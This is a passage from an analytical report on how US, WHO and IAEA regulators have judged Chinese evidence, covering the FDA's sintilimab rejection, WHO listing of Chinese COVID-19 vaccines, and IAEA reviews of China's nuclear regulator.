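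That number later served as evidence against Chinese data in general. A slide published with Singh (2022), in *FDA Opening Remarks*, attributes to China's regulator a 2016 report that 80% of the country's clinical trial data were "fraudulent or substandard". Chinese officials objected that withdrawal did not prove fraud. A company might have withdrawn because a hospital had lost its records, because the study had been run carelessly, or because a minor generic drug wasn't worth the cost of defending.

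Some companies surely withdrew applications to avoid being caught, but nobody knows how many. The 80% figure is therefore the share of applications that companies would not defend. That share is troubling, but it is poor evidence about a trial that began three years later under stricter rules.

### Why the FDA turned down sintilimab

American law allows the FDA to approve a drug entirely on foreign data if the data apply to American patients and medical practice, the investigators are competent, and the FDA can validate the data by inspection or other suitable means. Bollyky (2026) told Congress in July 2026 that a 2008 rule change had also made it easier to submit foreign studies that the FDA had not overseen, and that companies used the change to cut costs and find patients who had not yet received other treatments.

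The US application for sintilimab tested how far this permission went. Sintilimab is a checkpoint inhibitor, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumors. The Chinese company Innovent developed it with the American company Eli Lilly, and their application relied on ORIENT-11, a trial held only in China. The FDA counted at least 25 cancer-drug programs that used only Chinese patients, so the decision mattered for other drugs too.

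ORIENT-11 enrolled 397 patients with previously untreated, advanced nonsquamous lung cancer. All received chemotherapy, two thirds with sintilimab and the rest with a placebo. The trial measured progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grew or the patient died. The median was 8.9 months with sintilimab and 5.0 months with the placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.48, meaning that at any given time patients on sintilimab had about half the risk of progression or death.

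The FDA's strongest objection was that ORIENT-11 compared sintilimab with chemotherapy alone, which doctors in the United States would no longer have offered these patients. Adding a similar drug, pembrolizumab, to chemotherapy had already been shown to prolong life, and the FDA gave that combination full approval on 20 August 2018, three days before ORIENT-11 enrolled its first patient. The trial could therefore show that sintilimab was better than an outdated treatment, but not whether it was as good as the current one.

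ORIENT-11's use of progression-free survival as its endpoint added to the problem, because a drug can delay a tumor's growth without helping patients live longer. The trial had no formal plan for testing overall survival, and nearly half of the placebo group switched to sintilimab during the trial, which makes survival harder to compare. The FDA responded that other drugs of this type had shown a survival benefit despite such switching. In 2017 it had given pembrolizumab provisional approval based on progression-free survival, but by 2022 American patients had several options known to extend life.

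Singh, then director of one of the FDA's cancer divisions, also argued that the patients were too different from Americans with the disease. The table uses the FDA's figures and includes KEYNOTE-189, the trial that supported pembrolizumab's full approval.

| | US patients | KEYNOTE-189 | ORIENT-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | about 70 | 64 | 61 |
| Male | about 50% | 59% | 76% |
| Current or former smokers | about 85% | 88% | 65% |
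| Black | about 15% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Asian | about 6% | 2.9% | 100% |

ORIENT-11's patients differed more from American patients on every measure, but KEYNOTE-189's were not representative either. Only 2.3% of them were Black, yet the FDA had approved pembrolizumab. Lack of diversity therefore explains the FDA's decision less well than the outdated comparison does. Other differences were harder to judge. For example, 69% of ORIENT-11 patients had taken at least one herbal medicine, whose effect was unknown.

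The inspectors' findings were less damaging. At both sites they visited, investigators had underreported side effects and the other medicines patients were taking, and the sites took corrective action. A more serious ethical problem was that the patients' consent form did not mention China's approval of the pembrolizumab combination in March 2019, while ORIENT-11 was under way.

#### The sponsor's complaint

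Innovent told the committee that it had designed the trial for approval in China. It decided to apply in the United States after seeing the early results and after an FDA comment at a 2019 cancer conference that suggested openness to Chinese data. It met the FDA three times in 2020 and said it had followed the agency's advice in good faith. According to the company, the FDA indicated at those meetings that it might ask for data from more typical American patients after approval. Innovent's representative said the agency's view of drugs developed in China had "recently changed".

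This complaint has some merit. BioCentury's *Interpreting FDA decisions on China-only data packages* (2022) reported that the FDA was cracking down on such applications only three years after saying it was open to them as a way for companies to compete on price. But ORIENT-11 had begun before the 2019 comment, so the comment cannot excuse the trial's choice of comparator or endpoint. The FDA said that if the companies had consulted it earlier, it would have advised them to test sintilimab directly against an approved drug of the same type.

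In February 2022 the advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run another trial before the FDA decided. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) record that the committee found the drug's efficacy and safety convincing and did not expect very different results in Americans. Most members still wanted proof, preferably from a trial in several regions. The dissenter thought such trials were ideal but did not want to make them a fixed requirement for approval.

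Innovent offered to run a study of 150 patients in the United States, Europe and China comparing two doses of sintilimab. The study would have shown how Americans responded to the drug, but not how it compared with treatments already available to them. The FDA rejected the plan and later declined to approve the drug.

Both sides argued from the shared guidelines. Innovent relied on the rules for using foreign data, including E5 on ethnic differences. The FDA replied that E5 was not meant for a drug so similar to ones already on the market, and that following E17, on trials in several regions, would have led the company to consult foreign regulators earlier. The guidelines left the FDA to decide how much evidence was enough.

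### Chinese cancer drugs that the FDA approved

The FDA did not stop approving Chinese drugs. Three that it approved in the following two years had evidence that sintilimab lacked.

| Drug and cancer | Where the main trials took place | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sintilimab, lung | China | Chemotherapy, already outdated in the United States | Declined, 2022 |
| Toripalimab, nasopharyngeal | Mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore | Chemotherapy, still standard in the United States | Approved, 2023 |
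| Fruquintinib, colorectal | China, and a second trial in the United States, Europe, Japan and Australia | Placebo, in patients with few options left | Approved, 2023 |
| Tislelizumab, esophageal | Asia, Europe and North America | Chemotherapy, in patients whose earlier treatment had failed | Approved, 2024 |

All three approved drugs improved overall survival. Fruquintinib and tislelizumab also had results from Western patients. Toripalimab's main trial had no such results, but the drug treats nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose and is rare in the United States but common in southern China. The FDA had not yet approved an immunotherapy for it. The agency had said that a rare disease and an unmet medical need were among the grounds on which it could be flexible.

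In April 2025 the FDA approved penpulimab, another Chinese antibody for the same cancer. Goodwin notes that FDA inspectors had visited trial sites in China before the approval.

Treating a rare disease was not enough by itself to win a drug approval on mainly Chinese data. According to MedPath, the FDA also rejected Hutchmed's surufatinib because it relied on data from a single country. The drug treats neuroendocrine tumors, which are uncommon, and the company had added a small American study to its two Chinese trials.

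Newer Chinese drugs raise a harder question because some may be better than anything sold in the United States. In a Chinese lung-cancer trial, patients who took ivonescimab, from the Chinese company Akeso and its American partner Summit, had a 49% lower risk of progression or death than those on pembrolizumab. Pembrolizumab is a current American treatment, so the trial avoids the main objection to sintilimab. BioSpace's *Summit, Merck must navigate new regulatory terrain in China-first cancer landscape* reports that the companies were still gathering evidence from Western patients in July 2026. It also quotes Singh, who has since left the FDA, as saying that novel Chinese drugs have "completely transformed the conversation".

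### Scientific and protectionist motives in US policy

China now supplies far more of the world's clinical evidence than it did when the FDA opened its Beijing office. According to BioSpace, it hosted fewer than 8% of global trials in 2010 and overtook the United States in newly registered trials by 2020. The United States has tightened its policy on this evidence since 2025, for several reasons.

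In June 2025 the FDA stopped new trials that sent Americans' living cells to China and other "hostile countries" for genetic engineering, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA halts new clinical trials that export Americans’ cells to foreign labs* (2025). The agency objected to an exemption that had let companies send samples, including DNA, abroad for processing despite a federal rule on sensitive data. It was worried about security, because others might obtain the cells and genetic information, and did not claim that Chinese laboratories did poor work.

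In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a draft report that would bar the FDA from considering Chinese data in applications to begin human trials in the United States. BioCentury's *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026) points out that the report is not binding, and that the ethical concerns lawmakers raised about Chinese trials are not unique to China. The law firm Hogan Lovells advised companies to prepare anyway, because such a ban could also apply to new data for trials the FDA had already allowed.

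Deaths in Chinese trials then strengthened the lawmakers' case. One of the patients who died was a man with scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, who had received an experimental treatment that alters immune cells inside the body. Chinese rules at the time required hospitals to report such deaths to ethics committees and regulators but not to the public. Caixin Global (2026) reports that in August lawmakers asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had inspected the trial site within the previous 12 months.

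The inspection demand could work as a ban on Chinese trial data, even though it sounds like a quality check. The FDA had only ever inspected ten of the 48 sites in ORIENT-11. If the rule applied to every site, the FDA would have had to visit all 48 within a year to accept that one trial.

The FDA's response in September 2026 was milder. Four senior officials denied being protectionist and promised more foreign inspections, including inspections of the earliest human trials. They also said that sponsors and investigators "must open their doors to the FDA" (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data*). That condition applies to every country and follows from the long-standing rule that the FDA must be able to validate foreign data.

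Recent evidence also supports the scientific concern. According to RAPS, the FDA wrote to several Chinese testing laboratories in 2026 about falsified data. In November, the Select Committee on the CCP's *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) publicized an allegation from a book that argues against American dependence on Chinese medicines. If the allegation is correct, the FDA would have good reason to reject data from that hospital, but not from every hospital in China.

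Other measures plainly aim to bring research back to the United States. The health department announced Operation TrialBlazer in June 2026 to speed up early-stage American trials, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig treats it as industrial policy. BioSpace's *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*, an opinion article, describes a proposal to halve the FDA's application fee for drugs first tested in humans in the United States. The discount would save applicants about $2.3 million but would not affect the reliability of Chinese trials.

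The government has also acted against Chinese biotechnology companies themselves. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed banning some American investments in them. Under the BIOSECURE Act, the White House budget office must publish a first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December, according to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

The scientific reading explains the sintilimab decision well, since the FDA could have made the same objections to a French trial that compared a drug with an outdated treatment. It also explains the demand for access to trial sites, but not the fee discount or a ban on all Chinese data, which make more sense as protection for American research or as pressure on a rival. A Chinese company can answer the scientific objections by testing its drug against the current American treatment in several countries and letting inspectors in, but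 better evidence would not help it against a rule that excludes data because they come from China.

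## WHO listing of Chinese COVID-19 vaccines and Western non-recognition

The FDA and China's regulator usually judge each other's evidence directly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a third party, WHO, assessed vaccines for any country that wanted its advice. In 2021 it listed two Chinese vaccines for emergency use. The United States and Britain later admitted travelers who had taken them, but neither authorized them for its own population. China never authorized the German company BioNTech's vaccine for general use on the mainland, although WHO had listed it too.

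### How the Emergency Use Listing works

WHO created the first version of its emergency use listing in response to the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak. The listing covers unlicensed products in an emergency, when people may accept less certainty than usual about safety and efficacy. WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022) describes the main steps.

1. The manufacturer applies and submits a dossier on the product's quality, safety and efficacy. The remaining trials must already be under way.
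2. WHO arranges to share information with the regulator that oversees the product, usually in the country where it is made, so that it can draw on that regulator's work.
3. A group of outside experts, some of them from national regulators, reviews the dossier and sends the company questions through WHO staff. This usually takes three months, or one month if the application arrives during the emergency.
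4. Inspectors read existing reports on the factory and may visit it, along with the trial sites.
5. A second group of experts weighs the risks and benefits. It advises WHO whether to list the product and on what conditions.
6. WHO decides, publishes a summary and reconsiders the listing every 12 months. It can restrict or revoke a listing if a problem emerges.

This text is later than both Chinese listings, but WHO's 2021 assessment reports describe the same stages. Both companies submitted their dossiers in the Common Technical Document format, which China had adopted as a member of ICH.

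A listing does not authorize a vaccine anywhere, because each country decides for itself. It mainly helps United Nations agencies that buy vaccines and countries whose regulators have too few staff to review a full dossier. Those regulators can use WHO's assessment instead, which is a form of reliance. By October 2021, WHO had shared more than 400 reports with over 100 countries and had also held workshops and individual discussions (Rodriguez, 2021). According to UN News' *WHO approves Chinese COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use*, a listing was also a condition for supplying COVAX, the international scheme that provided vaccines to poorer countries.

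### The listings of May and June 2021

The two Chinese vaccines came from the Beijing institute of the state-owned company Sinopharm and from Sinovac, whose vaccine is called CoronaVac. Both contain whole coronavirus, grown in cells and then inactivated with a chemical.

In February 2021, inspectors from WHO and South Africa visited both Beijing plants, with Chinese regulators as observers. WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing of COVID-19 Vaccine (Vero Cell), Inactivated* (2021), its assessment of CoronaVac, reports five major deficiencies at Sinovac but no critical ones. The major deficiencies included poor records and sterile filtration that had not been fully validated. WHO accepted the plant in April after reviewing Sinovac's corrections and planned another inspection within 12 months.

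WHO listed the Sinopharm vaccine on 7 May and Sinovac's CoronaVac on 1 June. Sinovac had asked for a shelf life of 24 months and permission to vaccinate all adults. The assessors allowed 12 months, because Sinovac had no data beyond that, and recommended the vaccine only for people aged 18 to 59. They also set 12 conditions, which included monthly safety reports and studies in older people, pregnant women and people with HIV.

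WHO's separate advisers on vaccination policy were less cautious about age. In WHO's announcement of the listing, published by ReliefWeb, they recommended CoronaVac for everyone aged 18 or older. A health ministry that read both documents would have found different answers about its oldest citizens, who were the most likely to die of COVID-19.

### Why CoronaVac's results differed between countries

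Sinopharm had one large trial, in the United Arab Emirates and other Arab countries. GEN's *Candidate* reports that 40,382 participants received at least one dose of the Beijing vaccine, a similar vaccine from Sinopharm's Wuhan institute, or a placebo. From 14 days after the second dose, 21 people in the Beijing group and 95 in the placebo group developed symptomatic COVID-19. The groups were about the same size, so the Beijing vaccine's efficacy, the reduction in the rate of disease, was 78%.

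Sinovac had three smaller trials with very different results. The table uses the figures in WHO's assessment.

| | Brazil | Indonesia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 9,823 | 1,620 | 10,030 |
| Who took part | Health workers aged 18 and over | Healthy adults aged 18–59 | Adults aged 18–59, about 10% of them health workers |
| Cases, vaccine group | 85 | 7 | 9 |
| Cases, placebo group | 168 | 18 | 32 |
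| Efficacy | 50.7% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 35.9–62.0% | 19.0–85.1% | 65.4–92.1% |

Some of the spread is due to small case counts. An earlier analysis in Turkey, based on only 29 cases, put efficacy at 91%. Indonesia's result is so imprecise that it is consistent with either of the other two. But the intervals for Brazil and Turkey do not overlap, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the vaccine had worked equally well in both trials.

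How the trials found and counted cases probably matters more. In Brazil, 218 of the 253 cases were too mild to need medical help. The vaccine prevented about 43% of these mild cases but 84% of the more serious ones, and all ten hospitalized patients had received the placebo. A trial that missed many mild cases would therefore report a higher efficacy for the same vaccine. The Brazilian trial probably missed few, because its participants were health workers, who notice slight symptoms and can easily get a test. Three alternative case definitions gave efficacies between 51% and 54%, so the exact wording made little difference.

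Exposure also differed. About 3.4% of the placebo group fell ill in Brazil and 0.9% in Turkey. Brazil's longer follow-up (a median of 73 days, against 43) explains only part of that difference. A higher infection rate does not lower efficacy by itself, because the vaccine and placebo groups both face it. But health workers may inhale more virus from their patients, and a larger dose might overcome a weak immune response, though none of the three trials tested this.

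Variants of the virus explain little of the Brazilian result, since the analysis ended on 16 December 2020, before the gamma variant had spread widely. They became a bigger concern later. In laboratory tests, blood from vaccinated people neutralized gamma only about a fifth as well as the original strain. Sinovac also gave the two doses two weeks apart in its large trials, although a four-week gap had produced more antibodies. The shorter gap may have lowered the results everywhere, but it doesn't explain the differences between countries.

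### Thin data on older people

The Brazilian trial was the only one of Sinovac's three large trials to include people over 59. Its main analysis covered 419 of them, with two cases in the vaccine group and four in the placebo group. Six cases are far too few to establish efficacy, although the split looks like 50%. If the vaccine had no effect and the two groups were equal in size, each case would have been equally likely to fall in either group, and the vaccine group would have had two cases or fewer 34% of the time (22/64).

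The evidence for Sinopharm's vaccine was no better. WHO's *Recomendación para una lista de uso de emergencia de COVID-19 Vacuna BIBP*, a Spanish version of its assessment, gives no efficacy estimate for people aged 60 or over because the data were insufficient. WHO still set no upper age limit for the vaccine.

Better evidence on CoronaVac came from countries already using it. A study of 10.2 million people in Chile found that it prevented about 67% of symptomatic cases and 86% of deaths among those aged 60 or over. A study in Brazil, where the gamma variant was spreading, found only 42% protection against symptomatic disease in people over 70, and 28% in those over 80. Neither study was randomized, so differences in behavior or health could have affected the results. In October 2021 WHO's advisers recommended a third dose of either Chinese vaccine for people aged 60 or over.

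### European review and the rules for travelers

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a rolling review of CoronaVac on 4 May 2021, with Life'On as the European applicant (EMA, 2021). In a rolling review, a company submits data as they become available, before it formally applies for authorization. SHINE's *EU regulators start review of China's Sinovac vaccine* reported that Sinovac had not yet formally applied. The review never led to an authorization.

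Hungary authorized the Sinopharm vaccine on its own in January 2021, under a national emergency rule for vaccines that at least a million people had already received. In April it issued a certificate of good manufacturing practice, which the chairman of Sinopharm's vaccine subsidiary discussed in an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021).

The European Union's digital COVID certificate took effect in July 2021. A member state that lifted travel restrictions for vaccinated people had to do so for anyone who had taken a vaccine with EU-wide authorization. It could choose whether to accept vaccines that only another member state had authorized, or that WHO had listed. Spain accepted the WHO-listed Chinese vaccines from June 2021, but Germany did not until June 2022, so the same certificate could be accepted in one member state and not in another.

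The United States began requiring vaccination for most foreign air travelers on 8 November 2021 and accepted every WHO-listed vaccine, though American clinics still could not offer CoronaVac to patients. Britain added both Chinese vaccines to its own list of accepted vaccines two weeks later.

These decisions required different judgments. A border authority had to judge whether an already vaccinated traveler posed an acceptable risk. Refusing WHO-listed vaccines would have shut out millions of people whose governments had bought whatever they could get. A regulator that authorizes a vaccine exposes its own population to it, must oversee the factory, and has to consider whether patients already have a better option. For entry alone, the United States and the United Kingdom accepted WHO's decision without reviewing the trials themselves or having to endorse China's regulator. This amounts to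 level 4 for a narrow and temporary purpose.

### China and the BioNTech vaccine

BioNTech's vaccine, which the American company Pfizer sold in most of the world, uses messenger RNA (mRNA) to make the body produce a piece of the virus and learn to recognize it. The Chinese company Fosun acquired the rights to it in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan in March 2020, and later tested it on 960 people in the mainland province of Jiangsu. In July 2021 Chinese media reported that the Chinese regulator's experts had finished their review and that only administrative approval remained, but the regulator never granted it.

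Hong Kong has its own drug regulator and had been using both BioNTech's vaccine and CoronaVac since early 2021, so researchers at the University of Hong Kong could compare them during the Omicron wave of 2022. Among people aged 60 or over, two doses of BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 90% of severe or fatal cases, compared with about 70% for CoronaVac. After three doses of either vaccine, the figure was about 98%. The mainland's older population would have benefited from BioNTech's vaccine, but a third dose of CoronaVac could have provided much of the same protection.

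In December 2022 Germany sent 11,500 doses of BioNTech's vaccine to China for German citizens living there, after Chancellor Olaf Scholz had raised the matter in Beijing. Germany in turn allowed imports of CoronaVac for Chinese citizens in Germany. Neither government had authorized the other country's vaccine for general use.

### Scientific, commercial and political explanations

The simplest explanation for the EMA's position is that Sinovac did not complete an application, and the agency cannot authorize a vaccine without one. Sinovac's reasons are less clear. It may have expected a refusal or seen little profit in Europe, where the EMA had already approved four vaccines by May 2021. The EU later authorized an inactivated vaccine from the European company Valneva, so the type of vaccine was not the obstacle. The EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine (inactivated, adjuvanted) Valneva* records that the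 company withdrew the vaccine in 2023 for commercial reasons.

Sinovac's data were also weak and slow to arrive. WHO's assessors complained that the company had provided "very little data" on the Turkish trial, and they took most of the results from a draft manuscript that had not yet been peer-reviewed. Keaten (2021) reports in *WHO panel OKs emergency use of China's Sinopharm vaccine* that Sinopharm had released little beyond its efficacy figures when WHO listed its vaccine. A Western regulator with better-documented vaccines available had good reason to wait, regardless of its view of China.

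Scientific doubts are a weaker explanation for China's treatment of BioNTech. The regulator never published an objection to the vaccine, and Fosun had done the local trial that Chinese rules often require. A lack of urgency is a plausible explanation for 2021, when strict controls kept mainland infections rare and domestic companies could supply enough doses. It is much less convincing for 2022, after Omicron had killed thousands of people in Hong Kong, most of them older. China also authorized a Chinese company's mRNA vaccine in March 2023, so it did not object to mRNA vaccines as such.

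National prestige fits that sequence better, though no public document proves that it was the deciding reason. China had supplied its vaccines to dozens of countries, and in March 2021 its embassies began offering easier visa procedures to foreigners who had taken them. China Daily's *Sinopharm's COVID-19 included in EUL* (2021) quotes a company official who called the WHO listing a "leap forward" for China's vaccine as a global public product. Importing a competing foreign vaccine for general use would have undercut that message.

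### What WHO's assessment could and could not change

WHO listing gave both Chinese companies access to COVAX. DW's *WHO approves Sinovac vaccine for emergency use* (2021) noted that Sinovac had no confirmed deal with the scheme on the day it was listed. In July 2021 COVAX agreed to buy an initial 110 million doses from the two companies.

It is harder to tell how far the listing persuaded national regulators. Sinopharm's Wuhan vaccine is a useful comparison because it was almost as effective as the Beijing one in the same trial (73% against 78%), but WHO did not list it. By December 2021, 68 countries had authorized the Beijing vaccine and only two the Wuhan one, according to HTAC (2021), a Philippine advisory body. But most of that gap cannot be due to the listing. WHO's *Evidence Assessment* (2021) shows that 45 countries or jurisdictions had authorized the Beijing vaccine before WHO decided.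 At most, the listing helped with the later authorizations, and Sinopharm may also have promoted its Beijing vaccine more heavily abroad.

WHO's inspectors and reviewers obtained changes that a small country could hardly have obtained alone, such as the corrections at Sinovac's plant. But WHO depended on others for much of its information. It could not make Sinovac release full trial data sooner, and it used China's regulator as its reference authority for both vaccines. Sinovac's routine monitoring of side effects relied on a Chinese system that did not actively look for cases and covered only China, so WHO asked for studies in other regions.

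Above all, WHO had no power over regulators that could do their own reviews. It listed BioNTech's vaccine on 31 December 2020, four months before Sinopharm's, but this did not open the mainland Chinese market to BioNTech, and CoronaVac's later listing did not open the European market to CoronaVac.

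## Nuclear safety standards and international reviews of China's regulator

WHO could list a vaccine but could not make any country use it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organization in the United Nations system, has a similar role in reactor safety. It publishes standards and sends experts to review the regulators of countries that ask. China first hosted such a review in 2000. American experts took part in the reviews of 2010, 2016 and 2025, even as the United States restricted nuclear exports to China.

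### Safety, safeguards and security

The IAEA is better known for its safeguards inspectors, who check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept these checks in a binding agreement. According to the IAEA, only three of them had no agreement in force by 2025. Inspectors measure nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the country's declarations. If a country breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. China is one of the five states whose nuclear weapons the treaty recognizes, so it does not have to accept inspections, though it has voluntarily opened some civilian plants to them.

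IAEA inspectors have no similar right to examine a reactor's safety. Each country licenses and inspects its own plants, and the IAEA only advises. When the IAEA (2010) announced the end of a review in China, it stressed that the mission was "not an inspection, nor an audit". A safeguards inspector has to allow for the possibility that a government is cheating, whereas a safety reviewer assumes that the host wants to avoid an accident. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often combine these two jobs.

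The IAEA treats nuclear security, which is protection against theft and sabotage, as a separate field from safety, and reviews it by invitation too. In 2017 Joseph Sandoval of Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, led an eight-member IAEA team that reviewed nuclear security in China. China may have been able to accept him because an invited reviewer sees only what the host agrees to show.

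### From international principle to Chinese law

The IAEA's safety standards have three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals set out ten broad principles. The Safety Requirements turn these into conditions that governments, regulators and operators "shall" meet, and the Safety Guides recommend ways to meet them. The standards bind the IAEA's own operations and projects it assists, but otherwise they are binding in a country only if it writes them into its own rules.

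The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010) describes China's own tiers of nuclear safety regulation. The legislature passes laws, the State Council issues regulations, and ministries issue more detailed rules. All three are binding. Safety guides explain how to comply.

The first IAEA principle, that a plant's operator has the main responsibility for safety, shows how a standard moves through this system. A Safety Requirement calls for governments to assign that responsibility expressly, which China did in a 1986 State Council regulation. The 2010 reviewers wanted the same wording in a national law, and China included it in its 2017 Nuclear Safety Law.

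China relied so heavily on the IAEA's standards that it sometimes delayed its own rules to wait for an expected revision, which the reviewers advised against. Chinese rules still did not fully match the standards, although World Nuclear News' *China issues white paper on nuclear safety* quotes the government's claim that the industry has "always developed in line with the latest safety standards". In 2016 foreign reviewers found that China still had to bring its regulations on research reactors and fuel plants into line with the IAEA's, and in 2025 another team asked for a better process for keeping Chinese rules up to date. China has therefore reached level 2, common written requirements, for much but not all of its nuclear program.

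### How a review mission works

China has hosted the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions, which examine a country's nuclear regulator and laws. Separate IAEA teams review individual plants. One such team completed a 17-day visit to the San'ao plant in eastern China before the plant began commercial operation (IAEA, 2025).

1. The government requests a review and agrees on its scope with the IAEA. In 2010 the two sides left out transport, medical exposure and nuclear security.
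2. The regulator assesses itself against the IAEA standards and sends the results with supporting documents. China's National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) admitted in 2010 that it urgently needed more technical expertise.
3. The IAEA assembles a team, mostly senior regulators from other countries, after discussing its composition with the host.
4. The team spends about two weeks interviewing officials and watching inspectors at work. In 2010 it visited seven sites, including a nuclear plant, a fuel factory, a hospital and a waste facility.
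5. The reviewers write recommendations, milder suggestions and examples of good practice, citing the relevant IAEA standard for each.
6. The host comments on the draft. According to the timetable in IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016), the team discussed its text with Chinese officials present and then considered their written comments.
7. The IAEA sends the final report to the government, which decides whether to publish it.
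8. Some years later, the government may invite a smaller team to check what it has done about each finding.

The visits can uncover problems that the documents don't show. In 2010 the reviewers worried that the environment and health ministries had overlapping duties for protecting workers from radiation. By 2016 the ministries could show the follow-up team an agreement on medical monitoring. But when the team visited a company that used radiation equipment, it learned that the work-safety agency had also recently taken on some of these duties. That agency was not coordinating with the NNSA, so the team kept the finding open.

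### What the reviewers found in China

| | 2010 | 2016 follow-up | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 22, including 17 regulators from 15 countries | 13, including 11 outside experts from 10 countries | 24, including 20 regulators from 17 countries |
| Reactors operating | 11 | 32 | 59 |
| Reactors under construction | 26 | 24 | 32 |
| New findings | 39 recommendations, 40 suggestions | 3 recommendations | No totals announced |

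#### Staffing

The 2010 review team worried that China was building reactors faster than it was hiring people to regulate them. The nuclear industry paid better than the NNSA, which had little freedom to raise salaries. The team told the government to give the NNSA more money and staff, and to let it compete for experienced people.

By 2016 the NNSA's nuclear departments, regional offices and technical center had 1,016 staff. The IAEA follow-up report puts the 2010 total at 321, but the figures in the report written in 2010 add up to 489, so the workforce had roughly tripled or doubled. On the more cautious figure of 489, staff per reactor in operation or under construction rose from about 13 to 18. This is a crude measure, since the same people also oversee research reactors, waste and radiation sources.

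The reviewers probably did not cause this growth. By the time of the 2010 mission, the government had already approved an increase to 331 people in the regional offices and 600 in the technical center, and the follow-up team found exactly those numbers. The mission may still have helped the NNSA hold the government to its promise.

The staff shortage returned as China kept building reactors. The mission described by the IAEA (2025) discussed two policy issues with Chinese officials, one of which was staff numbers. With 91 reactors in operation or under construction, the NNSA would have needed about 1,650 people to keep its 2016 ratio of staff to reactors.

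#### Independence

In 2010 the reviewers found no problem with the NNSA's place in the environment ministry, which did not promote nuclear power. They did see a weakness in the NNSA's technical center, which used subcontractors with links to plant operators. Another weakness was that the China Atomic Energy Authority, which represents the industry, controlled what China reported to an international database of reactor incidents. By 2016 the NNSA could report incidents to the database itself.

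The follow-up team called the NNSA "an effective and credible regulatory body" but wanted a law to guarantee its independence. Reviewers cannot tell from a law or an organization chart whether the NNSA would close a state-owned company's reactor against the wishes of the country's leaders. They could question officials about this but could not test it.

#### Legislation

An earlier IAEA team noted in 2004 that China planned to pass a nuclear safety law and an atomic energy law. In 2010 the reviewers told the government to speed up work on both, but neither had passed by 2016. The follow-up team that year could read only a 2013 draft of the safety law because the current draft was not public, and it had to accept officials' assurances that the law would still protect the regulator's independence. The legislature adopted the Nuclear Safety Law in September 2017 and the Atomic Energy Law in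 September 2025.

#### How many findings China resolved

The follow-up team closed 71 of the 79 findings from 2010, or 90%. It closed nine of them because it trusted China to finish the work. For example, it closed the recommendation to make operators' responsibility clear in new legislation because the draft safety law did so, but left open the recommendation to pass that law. China had resolved the other 62, or 78% of all the findings.

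Of the eight that stayed open, two concerned the overlapping duties for protecting workers, and three concerned the outdated rules for research reactors and fuel plants. The other three called for the new nuclear laws, a national strategy for radioactive waste and an explicit rule on independent checks of safety analyses. The waste strategy was still missing even though China had decided in April 2006 to join the international convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, according to China's *Sixth National Report for the Joint Convention* (2024).

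The IAEA warns readers not to use the number of findings to compare countries. A team that sees more or has a wider scope will usually find more.

### How two accidents changed incentives

Governments had little interest in exposing their regulators to foreign criticism until an accident in one country harmed many others. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only after a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout two days later. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident causes a radioactive release that could affect other countries, the convention requires the party responsible to promptly tell them, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, where and when. China joined in 1987.

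Plant operators also had a commercial reason to help one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. In 1989 Western and Soviet-bloc operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. WANO sends engineers from its member companies, including China's, to review one another's plants. It keeps the reports confidential so that staff will speak openly about mistakes, but the public therefore cannot check whether a plant has acted on its review.

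Governments went further with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. Its parties must keep their regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, and must report regularly on the safety of their nuclear plants. Other parties read the reports, send written questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting in Vienna. The convention does not provide for plant inspections or penalties.

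The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) shows both the reach of this system and its weakness. The 98 parties exchanged 5,481 written questions before the April 2026 meeting and left only 79 unanswered. Russia and Ukraine attended, although Ukraine had lost control of its Zaporizhzhia plant in the war. But 13 parties submitted no report, 11 others, including China, submitted theirs late, and a third of the parties asked no questions. At the meeting, 79 parties gave presentations, and the discussion groups agreed on only 57 suggestions in total, along with 164 "challenges".

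The Fukushima accident in March 2011 showed that a serious nuclear accident could happen even in a rich country with decades of nuclear experience. China stopped approving new reactors for more than a year and inspected its existing plants. The NNSA then required improvements, including better protection against earthquakes and backup power supplies. The 2016 reviewers judged that China had acted promptly.

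Fear of another accident persuaded rival states to share information, but they still refused to accept a common enforcer or make the international rules much stricter. Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require safety upgrades at existing reactors, but the United States and other countries opposed this. In 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which has similar aims but is not legally binding. They reaffirmed its principles in 2023.

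### Joint reviews of the AP1000 and EPR reactors

Regulators worked together in more detail when they had to license the same reactor, such as the American AP1000, designed by Westinghouse, or the largely French EPR. In 2006 American and French regulators started the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) so that countries reviewing the same design could share their analyses. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency supported the work.

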